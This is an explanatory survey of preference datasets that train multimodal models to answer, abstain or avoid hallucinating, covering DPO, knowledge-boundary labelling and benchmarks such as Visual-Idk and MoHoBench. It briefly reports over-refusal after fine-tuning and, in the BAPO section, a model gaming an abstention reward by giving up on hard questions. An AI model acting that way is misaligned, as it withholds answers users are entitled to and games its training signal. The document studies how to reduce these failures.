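# Preference data with correct, hallucinated and refused answers for multimodal models

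## Three kinds of answer and how a preference pair trains a model

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, video or sound as input alongside written text, and replies in text. Researchers often train and test such models on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. A VQA dataset contains images, questions and a reference answer to each question. The model's reply may be a correct answer, a hallucinated answer or a refusal. A hallucinated answer states as fact something that neither the input nor real-world knowledge supports. A refusal, or abstention, withholds an answer because the model lacks the information. A preference dataset pairs two such replies to the same question and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give the chosen kind of reply.

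Without such training, models rarely refuse. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found that three closed models abstained on 16.3% of unanswerable image questions when asked directly, but flagged 94.9% as unanswerable when a prompt told them to judge answerability.

The example throughout is a photograph of a suspension bridge, taken from the river bank. "How many towers does the bridge have?" is easy because both towers are in plain view, and the model answers "two" every time. An engineer could answer "Who designed the bridge?" from the same photograph, but this model never learned the answer and gives a different name on each attempt. "What stands on the bank behind the photographer?" concerns something outside the frame.

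### Unknown questions and unanswerable questions

A refusal is appropriate for both the designer question and the question about the bank behind the photographer, but for different reasons. The designer question is unknown, meaning that it has an answer but this model does not reliably give it. The question about the bank is unanswerable for any model because the photograph does not contain the answer.

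*Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division with two boundaries. The extrinsic information boundary separates what the image shows from what it doesn't. The intrinsic information boundary encloses what a given model can recognize in the image and the knowledge stored in its parameters. The tower question lies inside both boundaries, and the designer question lies inside only the extrinsic one. The question about the bank behind the photographer lies outside the extrinsic boundary, and improving the model would not change that.

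The designer's name is not in the picture either, but the designer question falls inside the extrinsic boundary because the picture shows which bridge it is, and outside knowledge can supply the name. Wang and colleagues assume that every question in an existing VQA dataset passes this test. If the photograph were cropped to two metres of railing, the designer question would become unanswerable too. In hard cases, two careful annotators could place the boundary differently.

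A question can also fall outside the intrinsic boundary because of poor perception. For example, a plaque on the near tower may carry the designer's name in letters too small for the model to read. To study missing knowledge alone, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only clear images with knowledge-heavy questions in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained refusals on both unknown questions and questions that are unanswerable by nature, so Song, Hu and colleagues describe that framework too narrowly when they mention only the second kind.

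Terms vary between papers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for text-only models, uses "answer unknown" for questions to which nobody has a documented, agreed answer, such as how many people will cross the bridge in the year 2100. It uses "underspecified context" for questions that more detail would settle, such as the one about the bank behind the photographer, which a wider photograph would show. Under the definitions given above, both questions are "unanswerable" rather than "unknown".

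A dataset builder can label an unanswerable question once and reuse the label for every model. An unknown question has to be labelled for a particular model at a particular stage of its training, because the label becomes wrong once that model learns who designed the bridge.

### Abstention and safety refusal

A model that declines to explain how to destroy a bridge may well have relevant information, but it withholds help because it was trained to treat such requests as harmful. This is a safety refusal, which differs from abstention even though the two can be worded almost identically ("I'm sorry, I can't answer that").

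*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts safety refusals together with other abstentions. It gives three possible grounds for abstaining: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) has an example of each. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous, since more than one film has that title. Asking who wrote an invented novel goes beyond what the model knows. Asking for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock runs against human values. Kirichenko and colleagues use a narrower definition, which separates refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from the abstention they measure. The narrower definition is better for preference data about knowledge, because a better photograph or a better-informed model removes the reason for abstaining but not the reason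 for a safety refusal.

The grounds for refusal are less clearly separated inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one unsafe, and an answerable twin for each. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six text-only models. A classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their harmless twins also told unknown prompts from their answerable twins, with an accuracy between 0.80 and 0.86. A classifier trained on the unknown prompts and tested on the unsafe ones reached only 0.58 to 0.63, not far above guessing. Itai and colleagues likewise found a component common to all three grounds. When they strengthened the internal direction for one kind of abstention, the model also changed how often it abstained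 on the others. If multimodal models share this structure, training on one kind of refusal could affect the other.

There is some sign of leakage with images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three multimodal models harmless but unanswerable image questions, along with an instruction to refuse only dangerous requests. Refusals rose by as much as 13.2 percentage points in the smallest model but did not measurably change in another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort refusals into those that cite missing visual evidence, those that cite safety, and those that give no clear reason. A model that says "I can't answer that" about the bank behind the photographer has replied suitably, but the reply alone doesn't prove that it detected the missing evidence.

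### What the loss does with a pair

Most of the work on these datasets uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. Each training example has an input $x$, a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the multimodal case $x$ is the image together with the question. A language model assigns a probability to any whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments it produces one after another. For one pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

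$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

and training averages it over all pairs in the dataset. The remaining symbols are these:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to input $x$ under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$.
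- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same reply under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of reply $y$. It is positive if training has made the reply more probable and negative if it has made the reply less probable.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.
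- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In the designer question, the chosen reply is "I don't know who designed it" and the rejected reply is a wrong name. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Later in training, the chosen reply might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected reply a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside the brackets is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss about 0.97.

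Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, so it is stronger when the model ranks the pair worse. The weight is 0.38 in the worked case and 0.62 in the reversed one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

The formula comes from an older, more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its two steps. The first trains a separate reward model to score replies, and the second trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that at the optimum of the second step, the reward of a reply equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid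 x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which is impractical to compute. But the standard model of preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for two replies to one input, so it cancels. This leaves the expression in the brackets, which contains no reward model. The cancellation requires both replies in a pair to answer the same question about the same image.

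The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it does not fix the probability of either reply. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen reply has lost almost two thirds of its probability. For the designer question, that probability could move to a second wrong name that appears in no pair. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a related problem. After DPO training, the chosen reply had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. A refusal that the original model almost never produced may therefore become much more likely relative to a fluent wrong answer and still be the less likely of the two.

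Other training methods use the same data differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the chosen reply more probable and ignores the rejected one. ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), needs no reference model. It adds a term comparing the two replies' odds, $p/(1-p)$, to the SFT loss. CPO, which *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced for machine translation, keeps DPO's comparison but drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. SimPO also drops the reference model. It compares the replies' average log-probability per token, so that length matters less, and subtracts a fixed target margin from the difference.

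The SFT terms address a weakness of pure comparison, but SFT alone also has a flaw. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen replies, the rejected replies became more probable too, because the loss did not penalize them.

None of these losses measures whether a reply is true. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) notes that SimPO's loss keeps pushing up the probability of the chosen reply, even once it is more probable than the rejected one, and whether or not it is factually grounded. The same is true of DPO. Anything the model learns about answering and abstaining must therefore come from the choice of pairs.

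### From an order of value to three pairings

The usual ranking puts a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a correct answer helps the user, a wrong one does damage and reduces trust, and a refusal does neither. Wang and colleagues assign the three answers values of +1, 0 and −1, which they also use to compute a trust score for a whole model. The ranking is hard to dispute for questions of fact, but how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal depends on the question. A wrong reading of an X-ray is far worse than a refusal, while a wrong guess about a bridge in a pub quiz is only slightly worse. A preference pair doesn't capture this difference because it records only which reply is better.

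Three kinds of reply, two at a time, make three pairings, and the ranking settles which reply is the chosen one in each.

| Pairing | Question about the bridge | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over hallucinated | How many towers does it have? | "Two." | "Three." |
| Refusal over hallucinated | Who designed it? | "I don't know who designed it." | A wrong name |
| Correct over refusal | How many towers does it have? | "Two." | "I can't tell." |

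All three pairings agree with the ranking, but they affect refusals differently. Preferring a refusal to a hallucinated answer makes refusals more likely, and preferring a correct answer to a refusal makes them less likely. A pair of a correct and a hallucinated answer contains no refusal, so it does not directly teach the model when to abstain.

The choice of pair depends first on the question and then on the model. Nobody can write a correct answer about the bank behind the photographer from this photograph, so the only available pair prefers a refusal to a hallucinated answer. For the designer question, all three pairs are possible because the VQA dataset supplies the true name. If the model in the example is trained to prefer the true name, it learns to assert a fact it had no means of retrieving. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a model on material absent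 from its original training raised the risk of hallucination. If a larger model names the designer correctly every time, training it to prefer a refusal to a wrong name would teach it over-refusal, which means declining questions it could have answered correctly. The larger model needs the pair that prefers the correct answer to the refusal.

Builders cannot observe a model's knowledge directly, so they estimate it from sampled accuracy, the share of correct replies when the model answers the same question several times. Because this estimate is specific to one model, a dataset made for that model may be wrong for another. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of most public preference data, which mixes replies from many source models and so cannot teach any single model the limits of its own knowledge.

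### Text-only origins

The scheme was used on text before it was applied to images. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (January 2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues built an "I don't know" dataset for Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta. They sampled ten replies to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A question counted as known only if all ten replies were correct; otherwise a fixed refusal sentence became the target answer. They fine-tuned the model on half of this data, then made preference pairs from the fine-tuned model's replies to the other half. They ranked a correct reply above the refusal sentence for known questions and the refusal sentence above a wrong reply for unknown ones, so no pair compared a correct reply with a wrong one.

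SFT alone made the model too cautious, and it began to refuse questions it had previously answered correctly. DPO reduced these refusals. In the best result, the model could tell whether it knew the answer for 78.96% of the test questions. With the DPO loss alone, which only compares the two replies, the model sometimes failed to produce the refusal sentence accurately, so the training loss also included an SFT term for the chosen reply.

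Two months later, Xu and colleagues sorted replies into correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, which they called helpful, truthful and untruthful, and used all three pairings. They chose the pairing by how many of a model's sampled replies were right. They preferred a correct answer to a refusal if all were right, a correct answer to a wrong one if only some were, and a refusal to a wrong answer if none were. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat with reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

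On arithmetic problems like those in the training pairs, wrong answers fell from 59.4% to 11.9% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 36.1% to 31.9%. The gain was much weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose reference answers were left out of training. Wrong answers fell from 73.8% to 40.4%, but correct ones also fell, from 24.6% to 17.0%. The share of attempted questions that the model got right rose only from 25.0% to 29.6%. Refusing at random would have left that share at 25.0%, so on unfamiliar problems the model seems to have chosen which questions to refuse only a little better than chance.

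In December 2024, Wang and colleagues applied the same ranking and repeated sampling to images and added unanswerable questions about the images. They also changed the rule for questions that a model gets right only some of the time, creating two pairs for each. The chosen reply is a correct answer in one pair and a refusal in the other, and the rejected reply is a wrong answer in both. Song and colleagues later stayed closer to the original method, with ten samples per question and the same two kinds of pair as Cheng and colleagues, but with an image in every input.

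## Sorting questions by what the model already knows

To measure sampled accuracy, dataset builders ask the model each question several times and grade the replies against the reference answer. They then turn the result into a label.

Repeating a question is informative because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so ten replies reveal no more than one. At a higher temperature, the model in the bridge example still gives "two" for the number of towers, but it names a different designer each time. For $N$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a question with reference answer $a$, the sampled accuracy is

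$$
A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ matches } a\,]
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The simplest recipe sets a threshold $\tau$ and labels the question known if $A \ge \tau$ and unknown if not.

### Three recipes

Song and colleagues built their dataset, Visual-Idk (for "I don't know"), from InfoSeek, a VQA dataset of knowledge-heavy questions, many of them about obscure subjects. To exclude wrong replies caused by blurred photographs or vague reference answers, they used a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, to screen the items. They kept an item only if the image was clear, the reference answer was precise, and the question required knowledge rather than just simple perception or reading text in the image. The designer question would pass this screen, but the tower question and a question about the wording on the plaque would not.

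They then sampled ten replies per question at a high temperature and set the threshold at 0.7. Visual-Idk has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, with about ten words per question and three or four per answer. About 60% of the questions are known, which is a high share for InfoSeek and the result of deliberate selection. In *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) graded two other models of similar size on 216,000 InfoSeek questions. The models averaged 1.82 and 1.86 on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct).

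A model may fail the screen because it doesn't recognize the bridge in the photograph, even if it has learned who designed the bridge. Asking the same question in text, with the bridge named, would distinguish this failure from missing knowledge, but the Visual-Idk procedure has no such step. A refusal is suitable in both cases, so the preference pair is still sound, but the label doesn't isolate missing knowledge as cleanly as intended.

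Wang and colleagues used a wider range of material: everyday photographs (VQAv2), pictures of things with Wikipedia entries (OVEN) and science questions (ScienceQA). They did not screen out perceptual questions, so their "unknown" label covers failures to perceive the image correctly as well as missing knowledge. They set two thresholds, 0.8 for known questions and 0.2 for unknown ones, and handled the mixed questions in between separately in training.

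They chose these values by fine-tuning the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on datasets built with different combinations of thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, then comparing trust scores. The widest band, 0.2 to 0.8, scored highest, which suggests that questions the model answers correctly only some of the time make poor examples of either answering or refusing. They didn't test a wider band, which might do better still. The experiment also covered only SFT data, which omits the mixed questions, so it doesn't establish the best thresholds for preference pairs.

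*Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds from the MMAU benchmark and asked Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct each question five times. The target answer was "I don't know" unless all five replies were correct.

The share of questions counted as unknown depends on how strict the rule is. It is 50.2% if one correct reply in five is enough for a question to count as known, and 63.5% if all five must be correct. The model was therefore never right on about half of the questions, always right on 36.5%, and sometimes right on 13.3%. The choice of threshold affects only that last group. Someone guessing among four options would miss five times in a row on only about 24% of questions, so the model must have been repeating the same mistake on many of the questions it never got right.

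### Grading the replies

All of these figures depend on a program that checks whether a reply is correct. The method that needs the least compute is string matching, which looks for the reference answer in the reply. It misses paraphrases, so it marks "a pair of towers" wrong when the reference answer is "two".

Wang and colleagues therefore passed every reply that failed string matching to a language model, Llama2-13B, which checked whether the reply meant the same thing as the reference. They compared string matching alone and the two-step method with human judgments on 200 replies, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. String matching scored 0.749 and the two-step method scored 0.885.

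The second check can recover correct replies that string matching rejected, but it cannot catch wrong ones that string matching accepted, such as "twenty-two towers", which contains "two". It can also accept replies too loosely. Wang and colleagues present as a success one recovered reply that treats England and the United Kingdom as the same country, which would be a mistake in many questions.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because models don't always reply with one of the options as worded. Ma and colleagues' model scored 49.2% when they extracted its answers by fixed rules, and 55.6% when GPT-4o-mini matched each reply to an option. For speech questions alone, the score rose from 42.0% to 50.8%.

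Their "I don't know" labels may come from the cruder grading. By their count, the model answered 49.8% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. A single attempt cannot, on average, be correct more often than that, so the count is compatible with an accuracy of 49.2% but not 55.6%. Different sampling settings could also explain the mismatch.

Missing a correct paraphrase does more harm than its share of replies suggests. It pushes the question towards "unknown", and the resulting preference pair teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer. Sampling more replies does not help if the model phrases its answer the same way each time. If the grader does not accept "a pair", a model that always writes it will score zero whether it is sampled ten times or a hundred.

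### Sampling noise

Even with a perfect grader, a handful of replies gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance of at least $m$ correct replies out of $N$ is

$$
P(\text{known}) = \sum_{k=m}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}
$$

The table applies this formula to a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time and one it answers correctly 90% of the time. The row for Wang and colleagues assumes ten samples because they give their thresholds as whole numbers up to 8.

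| Recipe | Correct replies needed for "known" | Chance of "known" at 60% | Chance of "known" at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7 of 10 | 38% | 99% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 17% | 93% |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 8% | 59% |
| Cheng and colleagues (text only) | 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

The rule of 7 in 10 hardly ever rejects a question that the model knows well, but it often accepts one below the threshold. The rule of 5 in 5 has the opposite fault. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the rule still labels it unknown 41% of the time. Wang and colleagues' mixed band makes both errors less severe. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time gets 3 to 7 correct replies in about 82% of cases, and gets 2 or fewer, which would label it unknown, in only about 1%.

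Which error is worse depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering scores $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which beats refusing when $p > c/(1+c)$. The trust score sets $c$ to 1, so the model should answer any question it gets right more than half the time, and labelling the 60% question "known" does no harm. Labelling the 90% question "unknown" loses an average of 0.8 points. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.3 times the reward for a correct one, and a threshold of 0.8 if it is four times the reward.

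More samples reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues used 30 per question, at which the 60% question would reach a threshold of 0.7 only about 18% of the time. But their training material contained about 340,000 questions, so each model they probed had to produce more than ten million replies.

In Visual-Idk, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.8% of the test questions correctly before any training, although 60% are labelled "known". It therefore gave wrong answers to at least 14 of every 100 test questions despite their "known" label, almost a quarter of the questions with that label. Sampling noise can hardly explain this gap. The model always took the most probable token in that test, which should usually produce an answer that it gives at least 70% of the time, the threshold for "known". Even a question mislabelled as known, with a true accuracy of 60%, should normally get a correct answer. Different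 prompts or graders in labelling and testing could account for the gap. The labels could also be a poor match for the tested model, since Song and colleagues give the same 60/40 split for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

Few builders check their labels by hand. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) presents a system that learns when to search the web about an image, and describes an audit of 200 questions that the system's own labels marked as needing a search. The audit was done partly by hand and partly by GPT-4o. Outside knowledge was necessary for 78.5% of the questions. For the rest, the model had the knowledge but reasoned badly. An unnecessary search still leads to a correct answer, but in refusal data the same error rate would mean that about one "unknown" label in five taught the model to withhold something it knew.

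### Labels belong to one model at one stage

Labels can differ greatly between models. When Chen and colleagues probed two 7-billion-parameter models on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 3.70 on the five-point scale and DeepSeek-VL-Chat 4.92.

Because probing large models is expensive, Chen and colleagues also tested whether labels from one model could be used for others. They trained a predictor to identify which questions Qwen-VL-Chat needed a web search to answer, then used it to decide when other models should search. On a mixed test set, the larger Qwen-VL-Max scored 46.5 without searching, 49.3 when it always searched, and 51.1 when it searched only for questions the predictor selected.

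This is weaker support for sharing refusal labels between models than it seems. The predictor recommended a search for none of the items in an image-captioning set, but for 84% of a set of Chinese questions that included fast-changing facts. It may have learned which kinds of question are hard for models in general, rather than the limits of any particular model.

Labels also become outdated as training changes the model. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this in text-only models in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it already answered most accurately and confidently, to disturb its knowledge as little as possible, then tested it again on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Among questions where the model had given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. Many of these questions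 may have stayed below 0.5 and so remained unknown. But a fixed "I don't know" label works against the increase in every such case, and Zhu and colleagues regard this as a cause of over-refusal.

To fix this, they run this short rehearsal first and drop from the refusal data any question on which the model improved. Among the questions left, they prefer those on which the model's replies vary most. This makes nearly identical questions less likely to get opposite labels. But if a model names the same wrong designer every time, its replies don't vary, so the selection tends to miss the confident errors that refusal training most needs to correct.

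Song and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are exposed to the same problem. Both groups probed the original model, fine-tuned it to produce refusals, and then ran preference training on pairs from that probe, so the labels described the model as it was before fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues had reduced this mismatch in their text-only work by sampling the replies for their pairs after fine-tuning.

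A more thorough solution is to relabel the questions throughout training. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-only models that answer questions by searching. At each training step, the model produces eight replies to a question, and "I don't know" earns a reward only if none of the eight is correct. The label therefore always describes the current model, and an unlucky set of replies affects one update instead of the whole run.

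In a trial without further safeguards, the model learned to earn this reward by giving up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than under a reward for correct answers alone. Liu, Yin and colleagues so mostly withhold the reward until accuracy on a validation set stops rising. After that, they still withhold it when the eight replies contain four or more different answers, which they take as a sign that the model is still exploring. This means a question the model can't currently answer may not yet count as one to refuse.

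### Measuring uncertainty without repeated grading

Sampled accuracy needs many replies and a reference answer. The simplest alternative is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which needs only one reply and no reference answer. Agreement, the share of replies that match the most common one, needs several replies but no reference answer.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested how well such measures rank a model's correct answers above its wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance. For Qwen3-VL-8B on OK-VQA, answer probability scored 0.525 and agreement among ten replies scored 0.436. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, answer probability fell to 0.241 and agreement rose to 0.478.

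The model usually settles on an answer in its written reasoning before formally giving it, so the final answer is easy to predict from the preceding text, whether it is right or wrong. When Welch and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, the score for answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475 on the questions affected. Agreement was not reliable on every task, and its score on a pet-breed identification task fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the model reasoned first.

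Some researchers use the model's internal activity instead, partly because LLaVA-7B can give wrong answers with high confidence to unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. *FaithSCAN* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of uncertainty in this activity while the model produces a single answer. *HARMONY* (2025) combines internal activity with the answer's text and its probability.

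Internal signals may fail to reveal some wrong answers, just as agreement between a model's answers fails when it repeats one mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of text-only models, concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. It separates errors of association, which draw on real associations with the subject, from unassociated errors, which do not. For example, a model asked who built a bridge would make an error of association if it named a famous engineer who built others nearby. A Llama model trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that led to errors of association. According to the study, unassociated errors have similar internal states, so refusal learned on some carries over to others. Errors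 of association vary too much internally for the model to learn to refuse them consistently.

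## Making questions that the image, video or sound cannot answer

The builder labels a question as unanswerable based on how they made it, so it needs no sampling, unlike an unknown question. If the input does contain the answer, the label is wrong and the preference pair teaches over-refusal. The question is also of little use if its wording alone shows that it is unanswerable, because the model can learn to refuse without using the input.

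### Questions taken from other images

The easiest method is to pair a question written for one image with a different image. Wang and colleagues made some of their unanswerable data by shuffling the images and questions of a VQA dataset. *YTCommentQA* (2024) describes earlier work that also added irrelevant questions to such datasets. For example, the bridge photograph might get the question "What color is the horse?", although it shows no horse. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) uses this question to illustrate the fault that such data should correct, which is that a VQA system may reply "brown" with very high confidence.

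Some shuffled questions remain answerable by accident, such as "Is it daytime?", which suits almost any outdoor photograph. Many of the others are too easy, because the model only has to notice that an object is missing. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the "absurd" questions of the TDIUC dataset, which ask about objects that the image lacks. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 95.1% on them without any refusal training, but only 41.3% on UNK-VQA, which changes the question or the image in subtler ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B found the absurd questions harder and scored 47.4%.

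### Questions written by a strong model

To get harder questions, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o an image and asked it for two questions. One had to contain a false assumption about something in the picture, such as "Why is the drawbridge raised?" for the suspension bridge. The other had to depend on information missing from the picture, such as the question about the bank behind the photographer.

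Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to keep only questions that concern something the image doesn't show, contain a false or misleading premise, or ask for information the image doesn't provide. They also dropped questions that the original model already refused.

The last criterion is too loose. "Who designed the bridge?" also asks for information that the image doesn't provide, but a well-informed model can answer it. The check may therefore accept unknown questions as unanswerable. GPT-4o also checks its own questions, so if it misreads the photograph, the error can pass through both steps. Only the test questions were checked by hand. The recipe doesn't depend on GPT-4o, since the trained models performed about as well when Wang and colleagues used the open model Qwen2-VL-72B instead.

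### MoHoBench

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) generated questions on a much larger scale for *MoHoBench* and kept those that strong models failed to refuse. They defined four types of question, shown here with invented examples for the bridge photograph.

| Type | Example | Questions in MoHoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | "Why has the cyclist stopped halfway across?" | 3,122 |
| False premises | "How deep is the snow on the deck?" (there is none) | 2,623 |
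| Subjective or philosophical | "Does the bridge express a longing for connection?" | 3,983 |
| Vague description | "What is the thing next to the other one?" | 2,430 |

The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and HaloQuest, which mixes real and AI-generated pictures. For each of about 50,000 images, four models (o1, GPT-4o, QVQ-72B-Preview and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model) each wrote one question of every type. The prompt contained a definition of the type, three examples, and instructions to write a caption, a question and a reason why the question can't be answered from the image. This produced nearly 800,000 questions.

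Five models then responded to every question: o1, GPT-4o, QVQ-72B-Preview, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. o3-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal or an attempt to answer. The team kept a question only if at least three of the five models attempted it. Next, o1 checked that each remaining question fitted the definition of its type, which left just over 80,000 questions. Finally, the team chose 2,334 images that had questions of all four types and kept only questions of 5 to 45 words. The finished benchmark has 12,158 questions.

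The three-of-five rule selects questions whose lack of an answer is hard to notice, as Zhu, Duan and colleagues intended. But it also lets through questions that do have an answer, because strong models will nearly always attempt them, so they will nearly always pass. If 2% of the original 800,000 questions were answerable by accident, those 16,000 would make up a fifth of the 80,000 questions that remained unless o1 caught them, and o1 had written some of the questions and taken part in the filter.

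Team members rated only 100 questions, on a scale from 1 to 3, for whether they were unanswerable and fit their type. The average was 2.63, so at least 18% of the ratings were below 3. The definition of "context dependent" may contribute to the problem, because it includes questions that need background knowledge, and the designer question could qualify.

The filter also affects comparisons between models. All five filter models are among the 28 the benchmark evaluates, and the filter kept a question only if at most two of the five refused it. Their average refusal rate on the filtering replies therefore cannot exceed 40%, whatever their ability. The 21.3% average across all 28 models describes their behaviour on questions chosen because strong models answer them, not on unanswerable questions in general.

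### Whether to refuse subjective questions

About a third of MoHoBench's questions are subjective, the largest group, and most models refuse fewer than 5% of them. Zhu, Duan and colleagues consider this low refusal rate a shortcoming, because an image cannot answer a question of opinion and the models speculate instead of refusing.

The case for refusing to give an opinion is weak, however. Someone who asks whether the bridge looks elegant wants a considered opinion, and the model isn't missing any fact it needs to give one. The ranking of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers only makes sense if a reply can be factually wrong, and a clearly marked opinion usually can't be. The benchmark's grading partly allows for this, because it counts a reply such as "It is a philosophical question" as an implicit refusal if no definite answer follows. A model can therefore pass by discussing the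 question without reaching a verdict.

These questions are also a poor test of whether a model checks the image. When Zhu, Duan and colleagues sharply reduced the images' contrast, refusals fell only for the subjective type, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the text. Preference data about missing evidence would be cleaner without these questions.

Refusing may also be the wrong response to a vague question, because asking what the user means helps more. Chandu and colleagues left out the ambiguous questions when they tested models on UNK-VQA, arguing that a reply listing all the plausible answers should count as correct.

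### Altered descriptions of videos

UVQA, a dataset from Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, starts from a true description of a video. A program changes one detail, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a question that takes the false detail for granted. If the clip shows a cyclist crossing the bridge and a red train passing below, the three kinds of change could work like this:

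| Changed part | False description | Question | Reason in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A horse rider crosses the bridge | "What color is the rider's horse?" | The video shows no horse rider |
| Relation | The cyclist paints the bridge | "Which part is the cyclist painting?" | The cyclist is not painting the bridge |
| Attribute | A green train passes below | "How many carriages does the green train have?" | The train is not green |

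For objects and relations, Yoon and colleagues used the video dataset MOMA-LRG, whose annotations describe scenes as triplets of source object, relation and target object. The program replaces one element with another from the same category so that the false scene stays plausible. For attributes, they used captions from another video dataset, DiDeMo. A language-processing tool finds the adjectives, and the program replaces each with another of the same kind, such as one color or size with another.

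GPT-4 Turbo receives both the true and the false description, so it can state exactly why the question has no answer. Each label includes this reason along with a statement that the question is unanswerable. The evaluation can then distinguish a refusal with the right explanation from one with a wrong explanation. A model that replied "I can't tell, the video is too dark" about the horse would not get credit for recognizing the problem.

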